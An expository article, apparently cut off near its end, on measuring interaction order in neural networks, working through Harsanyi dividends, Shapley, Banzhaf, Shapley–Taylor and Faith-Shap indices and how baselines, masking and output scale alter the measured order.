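# Measuring interaction order and relational arity in neural networks

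## What it means for variables to act together

A neural network is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, or weights, are trained to fit a large set of examples. It takes in many variables, such as the words of a film review or the patches of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a category or the next word of a text. The effect of one variable on the output often depends on which others are present. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its order is the number of variables involved. Researchers who measure interaction order want to know how much of a network's output comes from single variables, how much from pairs, and how much from larger groups whose effect no smaller group accounts for.

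The number of interacting variables matters to anyone who has to check a model's decisions. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) suggests that people can consider at most about four variables together. A decision that rests on a seven-way interaction may therefore be hard to follow, even when each input is an ordinary English word, because a person can see the effect only by considering all seven together.

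### Two words and four scores

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a line from a review as its running example, "Her acting never fails to impress." A sentiment model, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, receives the line as six variables, one per word. To find out what a word contributes, researchers mask it by replacing it with a neutral stand-in, called the baseline, then run the model again and compare the outputs. In the *SPEX* example, masking "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative.

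The neutral stand-in depends on the type of input. Language models convert each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, mask a word by replacing its embedding with a fixed baseline embedding. For photographs, they replace a patch with a baseline vector in one of the network's early layers. For three-dimensional shapes made of points, they move all the points of a part to the center of the object.

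The comparison also needs a single number for each run. A sentiment model gives a probability p that the review is positive, and a common choice is to convert it to log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log odds are zero at an even chance, about 3 at a probability of 95% and about −3 at 5%. The rule that gives the model's score for every choice of words left in place is the value function, written v. So v(S) is the score when the words in the set S remain and the baseline covers the rest. (Kang and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which S lists the masked words, and their score is the model's raw output for the positive class.)

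The scores below are illustrative, not measurements. The words "her", "acting", "to" and "impress" stay in place throughout.

| Left in place | Input to the model | Score v (log odds) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both words | Her acting never fails to impress | +3 | 95% |
| "never" only | Her acting never … to impress | −1 | 27% |
| "fails" only | Her acting … fails to impress | −2 | 12% |
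| neither | Her acting … … to impress | +1 | 73% |

Starting from the bottom row, "never" on its own lowers the score by 2 and "fails" on its own lowers it by 3. If the two effects simply added up, both words together would bring the score down to −4, a probability below 2%. The actual score is +3. The gap between the two is the interaction of the pair:

v(both) − v("never") − v("fails") + v(neither) = 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 7

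The last term adds the starting score of +1 back once. Each one-word score includes the starting score, so subtracting both scores removes it twice.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, interprets the same four-part difference as a change in one variable's effect. The word "never" raises the score by 5 when "fails" is present and lowers it by 2 when "fails" is masked, a difference of 7. The effect of "fails" is 4 when "never" is present and −3 when "never" is masked. This difference is also 7, so the interaction belongs to the pair rather than to either word.

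A method that gives each word one number cannot represent the interaction between "never" and "fails". Averaging the two effects of "never" gives +1.5, and averaging those of "fails" gives +0.5, so both words look mildly positive, although each on its own makes the review worse. Kang and colleagues describe this error in methods that score one word at a time, which credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment.

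Interactions can also be negative. Kang and colleagues asked a visual question-answering model what was in a picture of a dog playing with a basketball. The dog patches and the ball patches contributed more together than the sum of their separate effects, which is a positive interaction. Patches showing different parts of the dog contributed less together than the sum of their separate effects, since one part is often enough to recognize a dog. A negative value may also arise because one variable switches another off, and Oh found that interaction values alone could not distinguish that case from redundancy.

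### From pairs to larger groups

Zhang and colleagues define the order of an interaction as the number of variables it involves. The effect of a single word has order one, and the interaction of "never" with "fails" has order two. A third-order interaction measures how the interaction of a pair changes when a third variable appears.

The review shows why this step is necessary. "Never fails" is praise mostly because "impress" follows it; "never fails to bore" would be an insult. Suppose, again for illustration, that with "impress" masked as well, the four scores become +0.5 with both words, −0.5 with only "never", −1 with only "fails" and 0 with neither. The pair's interaction is then 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 2, compared with 7 when "impress" was present. So 2 of the original 7 units belong to the pair, and the other 5 are a third-order interaction because they need all three words.

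In the strict sense, an interaction is the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups of the same variables. The number of scores needed for the calculation doubles with each added variable, from four for a pair to eight for a triple and 64 for all six words of the review. The Harsanyi dividend is the most direct formula for the subtraction, and other indices divide the joint effect differently.

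Kang and colleagues also found a fourth-order interaction that affected a language model's answers. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with no dilemma, in which the trolley is rolling away from the five people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. Asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever, the model gave the wrong answer, "false", 92.1% of the time. A method that scores single words attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". But *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. The interaction was between both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. Together, the four words probably evoked the famous version of the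 puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves lives.

The word "order" has a second meaning in part of this literature. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) always measure the interaction between two variables, and they use "order" for the number of other variables left in place during the measurement. Context size is a clearer name for this number. In the table above, the interaction is between two words and the context size is four.

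### Order, component count and relational arity

A network can use many variables without any interaction between them. Suppose a model estimates the price of a house by adding a fixed amount for each of six features. All six variables affect the output, but a garage adds the same amount whether or not the house has a garden. For any two features that add amounts a and b, the four-part difference is (a + b) − a − b + 0 = 0. Oh's version of the measure is also zero whenever the model is additive. By contrast, an alarm that sounds only if six switches are all closed also has six variables, but closing only five of them does nothing, and its whole behavior is one interaction of order six.

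Nor does order reveal how much machinery inside the network produces a behavior. In a language model, each token's embedding starts a running sum of numbers, and layer after layer adds to it. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, units that move information from one token's position to another's. The rest is a block of neurons, simple units that process each position separately. After the last layer the model turns the sum into a probability for every possible next token. A component is any internal part that researchers choose to treat as a unit: a neuron, an attention head, a whole block, or a learned feature, meaning a pattern of activity that may spread over many neurons. (*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is stricter. It keeps "component" for the parts of the architecture and treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.)

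The number of components in a model depends on which units one counts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with 234 to 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and blocks, and roughly 229,000 to 350,000 if one counts the neurons inside the blocks.

Even a simple task can involve many variables. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement, where a model must continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The task relates two things, the number of the subject and the form of the verb. But controlling the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, took about 100 neurons, and reproducing it almost perfectly took about 200. These totals count a neuron once for each token position where it matters. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times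 as many units when they used the outputs of the blocks instead of the neuron activations inside the blocks.

A hundred neurons can contribute to an output without forming a hundred-way interaction. If each neuron raises the score for "are" a little regardless of the others, their effects on that score are all first-order, as with the features of the house. Researchers measure separately whether components interact, by removing them in the same way as they mask words. Butler and colleagues did this with attention heads on a set of high-school history questions. Heads in early layers contributed largely independently of one another, while interactions became more important in later layers, mostly among heads in the same layer. Measuring interactions among input words doesn't show whether components interact because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, interactions among words describe the whole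 network and can't be assigned to particular neurons.

Relational arity is the number of roles in a relation that must be filled together. It is a property of the task and doesn't depend on the system performing it. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips give "bigger than" as a relation with two roles and a love triangle as one with three. "Between" also has three roles, one for the thing in the middle and one for each thing on either side.

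Halford and colleagues test whether variables act together by checking whether the relation among them can be recovered from simpler relations. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts seem to relate three things, a person, a game and a place, but they can all be recovered from one list of who played which game and another of which game was played where. Now add that Mark also played soccer at the school. Joining the two lists now implies that John played soccer at the school, which is not one of the facts. Splitting on the person or the place instead of the game also implies combinations that are not among the facts, so this version has an arity of three.

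A long task can have low arity at every step. To add 79 and 86 on paper, you add 9 and 6, write down 5 and carry 1, then add 7 and 8, and then add the carried 1 to get 165. Longer numbers need more steps, but no step combines more than two numbers. Halford and colleagues hold that the mental load of a task depends on its most complex step, not on the number of steps, so counting a box of peas is tedious but not difficult. Their count of variables is one higher than the interaction order because they include the result. Adding two numbers is therefore a relation among three variables, and an interaction of N inputs corresponds to a relation among N + 1.

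A series of steps that each combine only two inputs can produce a high-order interaction. For example, the product 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 can be computed one multiplication at a time, with two inputs to each. If masking a number replaces it with zero, the result is 210 when all four numbers are present and zero when any is missing, which makes it a pure fourth-order interaction. A network with many layers can build up interactions in the same way, so a high order measured between its inputs and its output is not evidence that any single step combined that many values at once.

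## The main interaction indices and how they differ

In the film review, the interaction between "never" and "fails" was 7 with "impress" in place and 2 with it masked. An interaction index is a rule for combining such values into a single number for the pair. Common indices can give different numbers for the same pair in the same model, and sometimes even different signs.

Most interaction indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might divide it. Here the input variables are the players, and v(S) is what the group S earns without the others. According to *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal), Guillermo Owen probably made the first attempt at an index for pairs. Two other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch then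 extended it to larger groups.

One small function of three variables is enough to compare the indices:

v = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃

Each x is 1 when its variable is present and 0 when the baseline replaces it. The score is 2 with x₁ alone or with x₁ and x₃, 3 with x₁ and x₂, and 7 with all three. It is 0 without x₁.

### Dividends and exact matching

The Harsanyi dividend of a set S is the effect that appears only when every variable in S is present:

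d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of variables in S. The score of S itself counts positively, the scores of sets one variable smaller count negatively, and the signs keep alternating down to the fully masked input. For a pair, this is the four-part difference from the film review. For all three variables of the example it gives

d({1,2,3}) = 7 − 3 − 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 4

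The same calculation gives 2 for x₁ alone, 1 for the pair {1,2} and 0 for every other set. These are the coefficients of the polynomial. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens recall in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* that every function of masks can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of this kind, and that the coefficients are always the dividends. Neural network researchers, including Ren, Gao and colleagues in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023), take the definition from John Harsanyi's 1963 paper on bargaining in games with many players.

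The dividends of all the subsets of T add up to v(T). For instance, the score with x₁ and x₂ in place is 2 + 1 = 3. If we replace each dividend in the sum by its definition, v(T) occurs once, and the score of each smaller set cancels because it occurs equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign. In the sum for all three variables, for example, v({1}) has a plus sign in d({1}) and d({1,2,3}), and a minus sign in d({1,2}) and d({1,3}).

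Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, prove this exact match and show that no other set of numbers achieves it. They conclude that a model built from the dividends encodes the same logic as the network. But the proof is an algebraic identity that converts 2ⁿ scores into 2ⁿ dividends, and it holds equally for an untrained network or a table of random numbers. An exact match is therefore not evidence that a network computes with the listed interactions. Whether a few large dividends can reproduce nearly all the scores depends on the network and has to be tested empirically.

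### One pair, several averages

A dividend describes a pair when everything else is masked. In the example, the interaction of x₁ and x₂ is 1 if x₃ is absent and 5 if x₃ is present, because 7 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 5. Now let x₃ be present with probability p. The expected interaction of the pair is then

1 + 4p

With more variables, each dividend on a larger set S adds d(S) multiplied by p once for every variable in S outside the pair. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens show that the dividend, the Banzhaf interaction index and the Shapley interaction index all come from this one expression. The dividend sets p to 0, the Banzhaf index sets it to ½, and the Shapley index averages over all values of p from 0 to 1. (Holding the number of other variables fixed, instead of averaging over it, leads to the measurements by context size.)

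The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value, which gives a number to each single variable. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a fair division of what the players earn. Add the variables one at a time in random order, and the Shapley value of a variable is the average change in the score when its turn comes. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, write it in terms of dividends:

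φ(i) = Σ d(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

The variables in a set share its dividend equally. In the example, x₁ receives 2 + 1/2 + 4/3 = 23/6, x₂ receives 1/2 + 4/3 = 11/6 and x₃ receives 4/3. The three values add up to 7, the full score.

For a set T, the Shapley interaction index is

I(T) = Σ d(S)/(|S| − |T| + 1), summed over all sets S that contain T

The index for the pair {1,2} is its own dividend of 1 plus half of the dividend of 4, which makes 3. In terms of random orderings, the index treats the two variables as one player and measures their interaction when that player's turn comes. The variable x₃ comes before the pair half the time, so the result is halfway between 1, the interaction without x₃, and 5, the interaction with it.

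The Banzhaf interaction index multiplies each dividend by 2^−(|S|−|T|) instead. Its value for {1,2} is also 3, since both indices halve a dividend that involves one extra variable. If a dividend involves two extra variables, the Shapley index gives a pair a third of it and the Banzhaf index gives a quarter.

Game theorists choose between indices by listing axioms, which are conditions an index should meet. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) starts from three. Linearity requires the index of a sum of two functions to be the sum of their indices. Symmetry requires variables with interchangeable roles to get equal values. The dummy axiom requires that a variable have no interaction with any other if it adds the same amount whatever other variables are present. Every index in this section meets all three axioms, so they don't distinguish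 between the indices.

Roubens and Grabisch add a recursive axiom, which determines the values of larger sets from those of smaller ones. For a pair, it requires the interaction to equal the Shapley value of x₁ when x₂ is always present minus its Shapley value when x₂ is always absent. In the example, these values are 5 and 2, so the interaction is 3. Fujimoto and colleagues regard this axiom as technical and "tailor-made", and derive the same two indices from conditions on groups of players that act as one.

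If a researcher merges two variables into one, the merged variable's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two separate values. This is useful when the choice of units is arbitrary, such as when a word may count as one token or two. In the example, x₁ has a Banzhaf value of 3.5 and x₂ has 1.5, and the merged variable has 5. The Shapley value doesn't have this property, since the two separate Shapley values add up to 17/3 but the merged variable's Shapley value is 5.

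Neither interaction index gives values that add up to the total score. Under the Shapley index, the three single values add up to 7, the three pairs add up to another 7, and the triple has a value of 4, although the function's score never exceeds 7. The excess grows with the order of the interaction. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that for a pure interaction of n variables with a total effect of 1, the pairwise Shapley indices add up to n/2.

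### What a limit on the order hides

A list of 2ⁿ dividends is too long to read when n is large, so researchers often set a top order k and report values only for sets of up to k variables. They usually want efficiency, the condition that the reported values add up to the difference between the full score and the fully masked score. To satisfy efficiency, an index must include the effects of order k + 1 and above in the values it reports.

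The Shapley–Taylor index, introduced by Dhamdhere and colleagues, leaves dividends below order k unchanged and divides each higher-order dividend equally among the subsets of size k in its group. With k = 2, the dividend of 4 on {1,2,3} is split among three pairs, so {1,2} has 1 + 4/3 = 7/3. Random orderings give the same value. Unlike in the Shapley interaction index, x₁ and x₂ stay separate in the ordering, so x₃ comes before both only a third of the time, and the average is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 5 = 7/3.

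Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that this is the only index that meets the three basic conditions plus efficiency and a further axiom called interaction distribution. Under this axiom, a pure interaction among many variables can be credited to a smaller set inside it only if that set has the top order, k. The index therefore suits readers who want lower-order scores free of higher-order interactions and accept top-order scores that mix interactions of order k and above.

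Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the low orders then describe only what happens when nearly everything is masked. They look instead for the values that best reproduce the scores of all masked inputs. If E(T) is the value of the set T, Faith-Shap minimizes

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²

The inner sum covers all subsets T of S with at most k variables. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n,s) · s · (n − s)], where s is the size of S and C(n,s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match those two scores exactly. This makes the index efficient. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other weighting of this fit meets both the three basic conditions and efficiency. Giving every masked input the same weight produces the Faith-Banzhaf index, whose top-order values are the Banzhaf interaction indices.

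| Index | {1} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Separating every order exactly |
| Shapley interaction | 23/6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Averaging an interaction over contexts |
| Banzhaf interaction | 7/2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | The same, with all masks equally likely |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 2 | 7/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | – | A short list that adds up to the score |
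| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 4/3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | The closest fit by a short list |

Faith-Shap also gives −2/3 to x₂ and to x₃, although neither variable ever lowers the score. These negative values offset the excess that the pairs would otherwise add. The fitted scores differ from the true ones by 2/3 on each of the six partly masked inputs. The Shapley–Taylor values reproduce the three one-variable scores exactly but are off by 4/3 on each two-variable score, so their squared error is twice as large under the same weights.

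Faith-Shap also takes fewer model runs to estimate, because its least-squares fit uses a random sample of masks efficiently. Tsai and colleagues tested this with a BERT language model that classified 15-word excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Estimating the pairwise values to a fixed accuracy took about 890 runs of the model with Faith-Shap, 2,800 with Shapley–Taylor and 4,000 with the Shapley interaction index. In one review, "I have Never forgot this movie", the strongest interaction was between "Never" and "forgot", at +0.82.

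An index with a top order of k cannot show that higher orders are absent. Consider a second function with no third-order term at all:

w = 2x₁ + (7/3)x₁x₂ + (4/3)x₁x₃ + (4/3)x₂x₃

With k = 2, the Shapley–Taylor values of w are identical to those of v, although more than half of v's full score is a third-order interaction. These values reproduce every score of w but miss three scores of v, and this difference in reconstruction error is the only way to distinguish the two functions at k = 2. Raising k to 3 also separates them, because k then equals n, where both Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap equal the dividends. Readers can therefore learn little about order from a table of pairwise values unless the researcher also reports how well the values reproduce the scores.

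Higher-order interactions can also cancel lower-order ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote, in which the score is 1 if at least half of the variables are present and 0 otherwise. With three variables, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the triple has a dividend of −2. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is therefore 1 − 2/2 = 0, so a researcher who looked only at pairs would find no interaction, even though no variable can raise the score on its own.

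In an example by Tsai and colleagues, the sign of an interaction depends on the index. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. A group earns one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in it because some pairs cooperate badly, and a person working alone earns nothing. The interaction of two people is +0.1 under Shapley–Taylor with k = 2, 0 under the Shapley interaction index, −0.091 under Faith-Shap and −0.113 under the Banzhaf index. Tsai and colleagues expect a value near −0.1, which is right for a group already at work. However, the dividend of a pair is +1.9, since two people earn 1.9 together and nothing separately. Because a lone worker is paid by a different rule, larger groups also have dividends, −3 for each group of three, +4 for each group of four and so on up to −11 for all eleven. A single irregularity near the fully masked input thus creates dividends at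 every higher order.

### Order depends on the basis

The dividends describe a function as a sum of ANDs, products that equal 1 only when all their variables are present. Other building blocks describe the same function equally well. The Fourier transform over masks uses parities, which depend only on whether the number of variables present in a set is even or odd. The Fourier coefficient of S is

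F(S) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(T), summed over all 2ⁿ sets T

In the Fourier coefficient F(S), each score v(T) counts positively if T contains an even number of the variables in S and negatively if it contains an odd number. Like the dividends, the coefficients reproduce the scores exactly, through v(T) = Σ F(S) (−1)^|S∩T|. F(S) is also the Banzhaf interaction index of S divided by (−2)^|S|. The example has only three non-zero dividends, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero. The coefficient is 3/4 for {1,2} and −1/2 for {1,2,3}.

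Three simple functions show how much the choice of building blocks matters. Each outputs 1 or 0, and parity outputs 1 when an odd number of the variables are present.

| Function of k variables | Non-zero dividends | Non-zero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND (all present) | one, of order k | 2^k, each of size 2^−k |
| OR (at least one present) | 2^k − 1, each +1 or −1 | 2^k |
| Parity (odd number present) | 2^k − 1, equal to (−2)^(order−1) | a constant and one of order k |

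For parity over ten variables, the dividends grow in magnitude with the size of the set, from 1 for each single variable to −512 for all ten. Their absolute values add up to 29,524, although the output never exceeds 1. In the Fourier basis, parity has a single interaction. AND over ten variables shows the reverse pattern, with one nonzero dividend and 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients.

In exact arithmetic, dividends and Fourier coefficients give the same highest order for a function. But researchers usually count only salient interactions, those above a chosen threshold, and this can make the two bases disagree. An AND of ten variables has a single dividend, of order ten, that accounts for the whole function, while its tenth-order Fourier coefficient is only about 0.001. A threshold suited to an output between 0 and 1 would remove this coefficient but not the dividend. Researchers who report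 that a network uses mostly low-order interactions therefore need to name the basis. The Fourier basis appeals to researchers mainly because sparse Fourier algorithms can find the large coefficients without trying every mask.

The relative size of an interaction also depends on the index. In the three-variable example, the third-order dividend is 4 of a total of 7, or 57%. If each variable is masked independently with probability 1/2, the squared non-constant Fourier coefficients sum to the variance of the score. First-order terms account for 75% of that variance, second-order terms for 20% and the third-order term for only 5%. The three-way interaction contributes heavily to the score of the unmasked input, but all three variables are present in only one of the eight masks.

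Statisticians have long split up variance in this way with functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which writes a function as a constant plus effects of single variables, pairs and larger groups. When the inputs are independent, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance. The Fourier transform over coin-flip masks is a special case. Oh describes Friedman's H-statistic, which takes a model's average output as a function of two features and measures the share of its variance that the features' separate average effects don't explain. The H-statistic summarizes a whole dataset, whereas the indices above explain one input. Other methods use derivatives instead of masking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes methods that integrate a model's gradients, its rates of change, along a path from the baseline to the input. Integrated Hessians extends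 this to pairs by integrating second derivatives, which measure how one feature's effect changes as another feature changes.

### AND and OR interactions

Much of the research on order in trained networks uses dividends, and the OR function is a practical problem for these studies. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes the sky from any one of several blue patches. Suppose there are ten patches and any one of them raises the score by 1. Each patch alone has a dividend of +1. Two patches together still raise the score by only 1, so each pair has a dividend of −1 to correct the double count, each triple has +1, and so on. This one rule produces 1,023 dividends, most of them of orders four to six. A researcher who counted them would conclude that the network relied on hundreds of separate mid-sized interactions.

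To avoid this, researchers added OR interactions to the list. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, split the value function into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and compute

AND effect of S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_and(T)

OR effect of S = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_or(N∖T)

Both sums cover the subsets T of S, and N∖T is the full input with T masked. The first formula is the ordinary dividend, which restores variables to a fully masked input, while the second removes variables from the intact input. An OR effect is thus an AND effect with the masked and present states exchanged. With these formulas, the sky detector has one OR interaction of order ten, meaning that any one of the ten patches is enough to produce the effect, whereas an AND interaction of order ten would require all of them.

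Ren, Zhang and colleagues split each score into v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + γ(T) and v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − γ(T), with a separate adjustable number γ(T) for every masked input. The AND and OR effects reproduce all the scores whatever the values of γ, because the identity holds for each part separately. There are almost twice as many effects as scores, so infinitely many lists of effects fit perfectly. To pick one, Ren, Zhang and colleagues choose the γ values that minimize the sum of the effects' absolute values, which tends to give a short list.

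Suppose that two variables each raise a score by 3 on their own and by 5 together. With AND effects alone, the effects are 3, 3 and −1, and their absolute values total 7. The minimization gives each variable an effect of 2 and adds an OR effect of 1, which reduces the total to 5 and replaces a negative AND interaction with a positive OR interaction. It leaves the three-variable example unchanged. The effects in that example must add up to the full score of 7, so their absolute values cannot total less than 7, and the dividends 2, 1 and 4 already reach that minimum. With OR effects alone, the total would be 33.

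The minimum is not always unique. Take a function in which x₁ raises the score by 1 unless x₂ is present:

v = x₁ − x₁x₂

The same function can be written as OR(x₁, x₂) − x₂. Both versions have a total of 2, as does every mixture of them, so the procedure cannot determine whether the interaction is an AND or an OR. Oh notes that an AND of two inputs, one of which is off in the case at hand, can have the same pairwise Shapley interaction as an OR of two inputs that are both on. If the baseline switches the first input off and the second on, that AND becomes the function above, and its pairwise value is −1, the same as for the true OR. The minimization gives the two different totals, 1 for the true OR and 2 for the AND. However, the label "AND" or "OR" describes how the score responds to masking and need not match the logical rule inside the model.

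## How masking, grouping, output scale and noise change the measured order

Every interaction index is computed from a network's scores on masked inputs. To get these scores, a researcher has to choose what replaces a masked variable, which parts of the input count as variables, and what scale to measure the output on. Each choice can change the order of the interactions found in the same network, and so can small errors in the scores.

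### The baseline

Take the function v = x₁x₂x₃ with all three inputs equal to 1. If the baseline is 0, masking any input makes the product zero, so the only dividend is 1, for the three inputs together. Now let the baseline be 0.5. The score is 1 with nothing masked, 1/2 with one input masked, 1/4 with two and 1/8 with all three. The dividend of the triple is then

1 − 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8

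Each pair also has a dividend of 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 + 1/8 = 1/8, each single input has 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, and the fully masked score is 1/8. A pure third-order interaction now appears as eight equal parts, and single inputs and pairs account for six-sevenths of the change in the score.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove a general version for products of this kind in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. If m variables have wrong baselines (ones that don't make their factors zero), the single interaction splits into as many as 2^m interactions, none of higher order than the original. With ten variables and three wrong baselines, this gives one interaction of order seven, three of order eight, three of order nine and one of order ten.

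A wrong baseline can also exaggerate an interaction. The same paper gives the example of (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) with inputs 3 and 4. Baselines of 2 and 3 give only an interaction of size 1. Baselines of 1 and 1 give an interaction of 6, single effects of −4 and −3, and a fully masked score of 2.

In regression, the order of the terms also depends on where a variable's zero point is set. *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014) uses an outcome that depends on (X₁ − 0.5)². This expands to X₁² − X₁ + 0.25, which has a first-order term in X₁. That term disappears if one measures X₁ from 0.5 instead of 0.

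A trained network has no formula that shows which baseline is right. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 baselines, including black pixels, average colors, noise and shuffled patches, on two image classifiers. To rank methods that score individual pixels, the paper replaced each method's highest-scored pixels with a baseline and recorded how fast the classifier's output fell. The ranking depended heavily on the baseline. In most cases, the classifiers still confidently predicted a class when the image was entirely baseline. The paper didn't measure interactions, but every dividend is calculated using the output on this same fully masked input.

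### Masked inputs unlike the training data

A masked input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to its unfamiliarity as well as to the missing information. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show this with a classifier that detects tumors in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, the prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They call this distortion missingness bias and report that it depends strongly on how much of the input they mask.

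Low-order dividends are computed from the most distorted scores, those of heavily masked inputs. With ten variables, the dividend of a pair uses only inputs in which at least eight are masked. Low-order OR effects are less affected because they come from removing only one or two variables from the intact input.

Suppose the distortion depends only on how many variables remain. If it grows linearly with that number, it changes only first-order effects. If it grows nonlinearly, it changes higher-order effects too. For example, if a score rises by 1 for each of the first two variables and then stays constant, every triple has a dividend of −1, every group of four has +2, and every group of ten has +8.

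Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, measured interactions in KataGo, a Go program. They used ten stones as variables, five of each color, and left the other stones on the board. The score was the log odds that white would win. Real games have about as many white stones as black ones, so removing stones at random creates lopsided positions that are rare in the training data. The average score leveled off on these positions, and most of the extracted interactions were of high order. When Zhou and colleagues subtracted a separate correction for each difference between the numbers of white and black stones, the high-order interactions became much weaker.

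The saturation is a plausible cause, but their derivation doesn't establish it. They approximate the leveling-off with a quadratic, whose alternating sums are zero at every order above two. The curve has to bend more sharply than that to produce interactions of order eight.

### Remedies and their costs

One way to keep masked inputs realistic is to fill the gaps with values that fit the visible variables, a method called conditional sampling. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that this can give an interaction to a model that has none. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂, where both variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the input at hand. If only x₁ is visible, the expected value of x₂ is 0.8, so the expected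 score is 1.8. The same holds if only x₂ is visible. The interaction is

2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6

The measured interaction comes entirely from the correlation in the data. Drawing the missing variable from its overall distribution instead gives an interaction of zero, but creates combinations that the data may never contain.

Image generators that paint over masked patches raise a similar difficulty. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A generator would replace masked snow with more snow, which leaves the evidence for "husky" in place, and it might replace the dog with snow too, which adds to that evidence. They instead compute, for each network, a baseline image that brings the activity in its last hidden layer to zero. This baseline removed information more efficiently than the fixed baselines and stayed closer to the training data.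 But it differs from network to network, so a difference in measured order between two networks could partly reflect their different baselines.

Researchers can also retrain the network on masked inputs, but this takes extra computation and means they measure the interactions of the retrained network rather than the original. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, which often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. For a single log-odds score, one linear correction multiplies all dividends by the same factor, while separate corrections can change the dividends of every order. The correction is fitted to make predictions on masked inputs match those on the intact input, which is a doubtful target for measuring interactions because masking an important word should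 change the prediction. Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on scores for single features and found that it improved explanations.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues learn the baseline. Because wrong baselines split a high-order interaction into lower-order ones, they look for the values that make low-order effects as small as possible. In tests on 100 artificial functions, the method found about 98% of the known baselines. They also masked random patches in 20 small photographs and added up the interactions that remained or newly appeared, after subtracting the amount found in pure noise. The total was 12% of the original strength with learned baselines, 40% with conditional sampling, and 66% to 80% with black, average or blurred patches.

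Learned baselines take a lot of computation and are questionable for measuring order. A procedure that minimizes low-order effects will tend to favor high orders. One version of Zhou and colleagues' Go method tends to favor low orders instead, because it adds an extra penalty on orders six to ten. Both methods, which come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, are reasonable for their purposes, but neither gives a neutral estimate of how many variables interact.

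### The output scale

Suppose three words in a review each add 2 to the log odds of "positive", which are −3 when all three words are masked. With one, two and three words in place, the log odds are −1, 1 and 3. The words don't interact. Converted to probabilities, the four scores are 0.047, 0.269, 0.731 and 0.953, and the dividends look quite different:

| Set | Dividend in log odds | Dividend in probability |
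|---|---|---|
| Each word | 2 | 0.22 |
| Each pair | 0 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0 | −0.48 |

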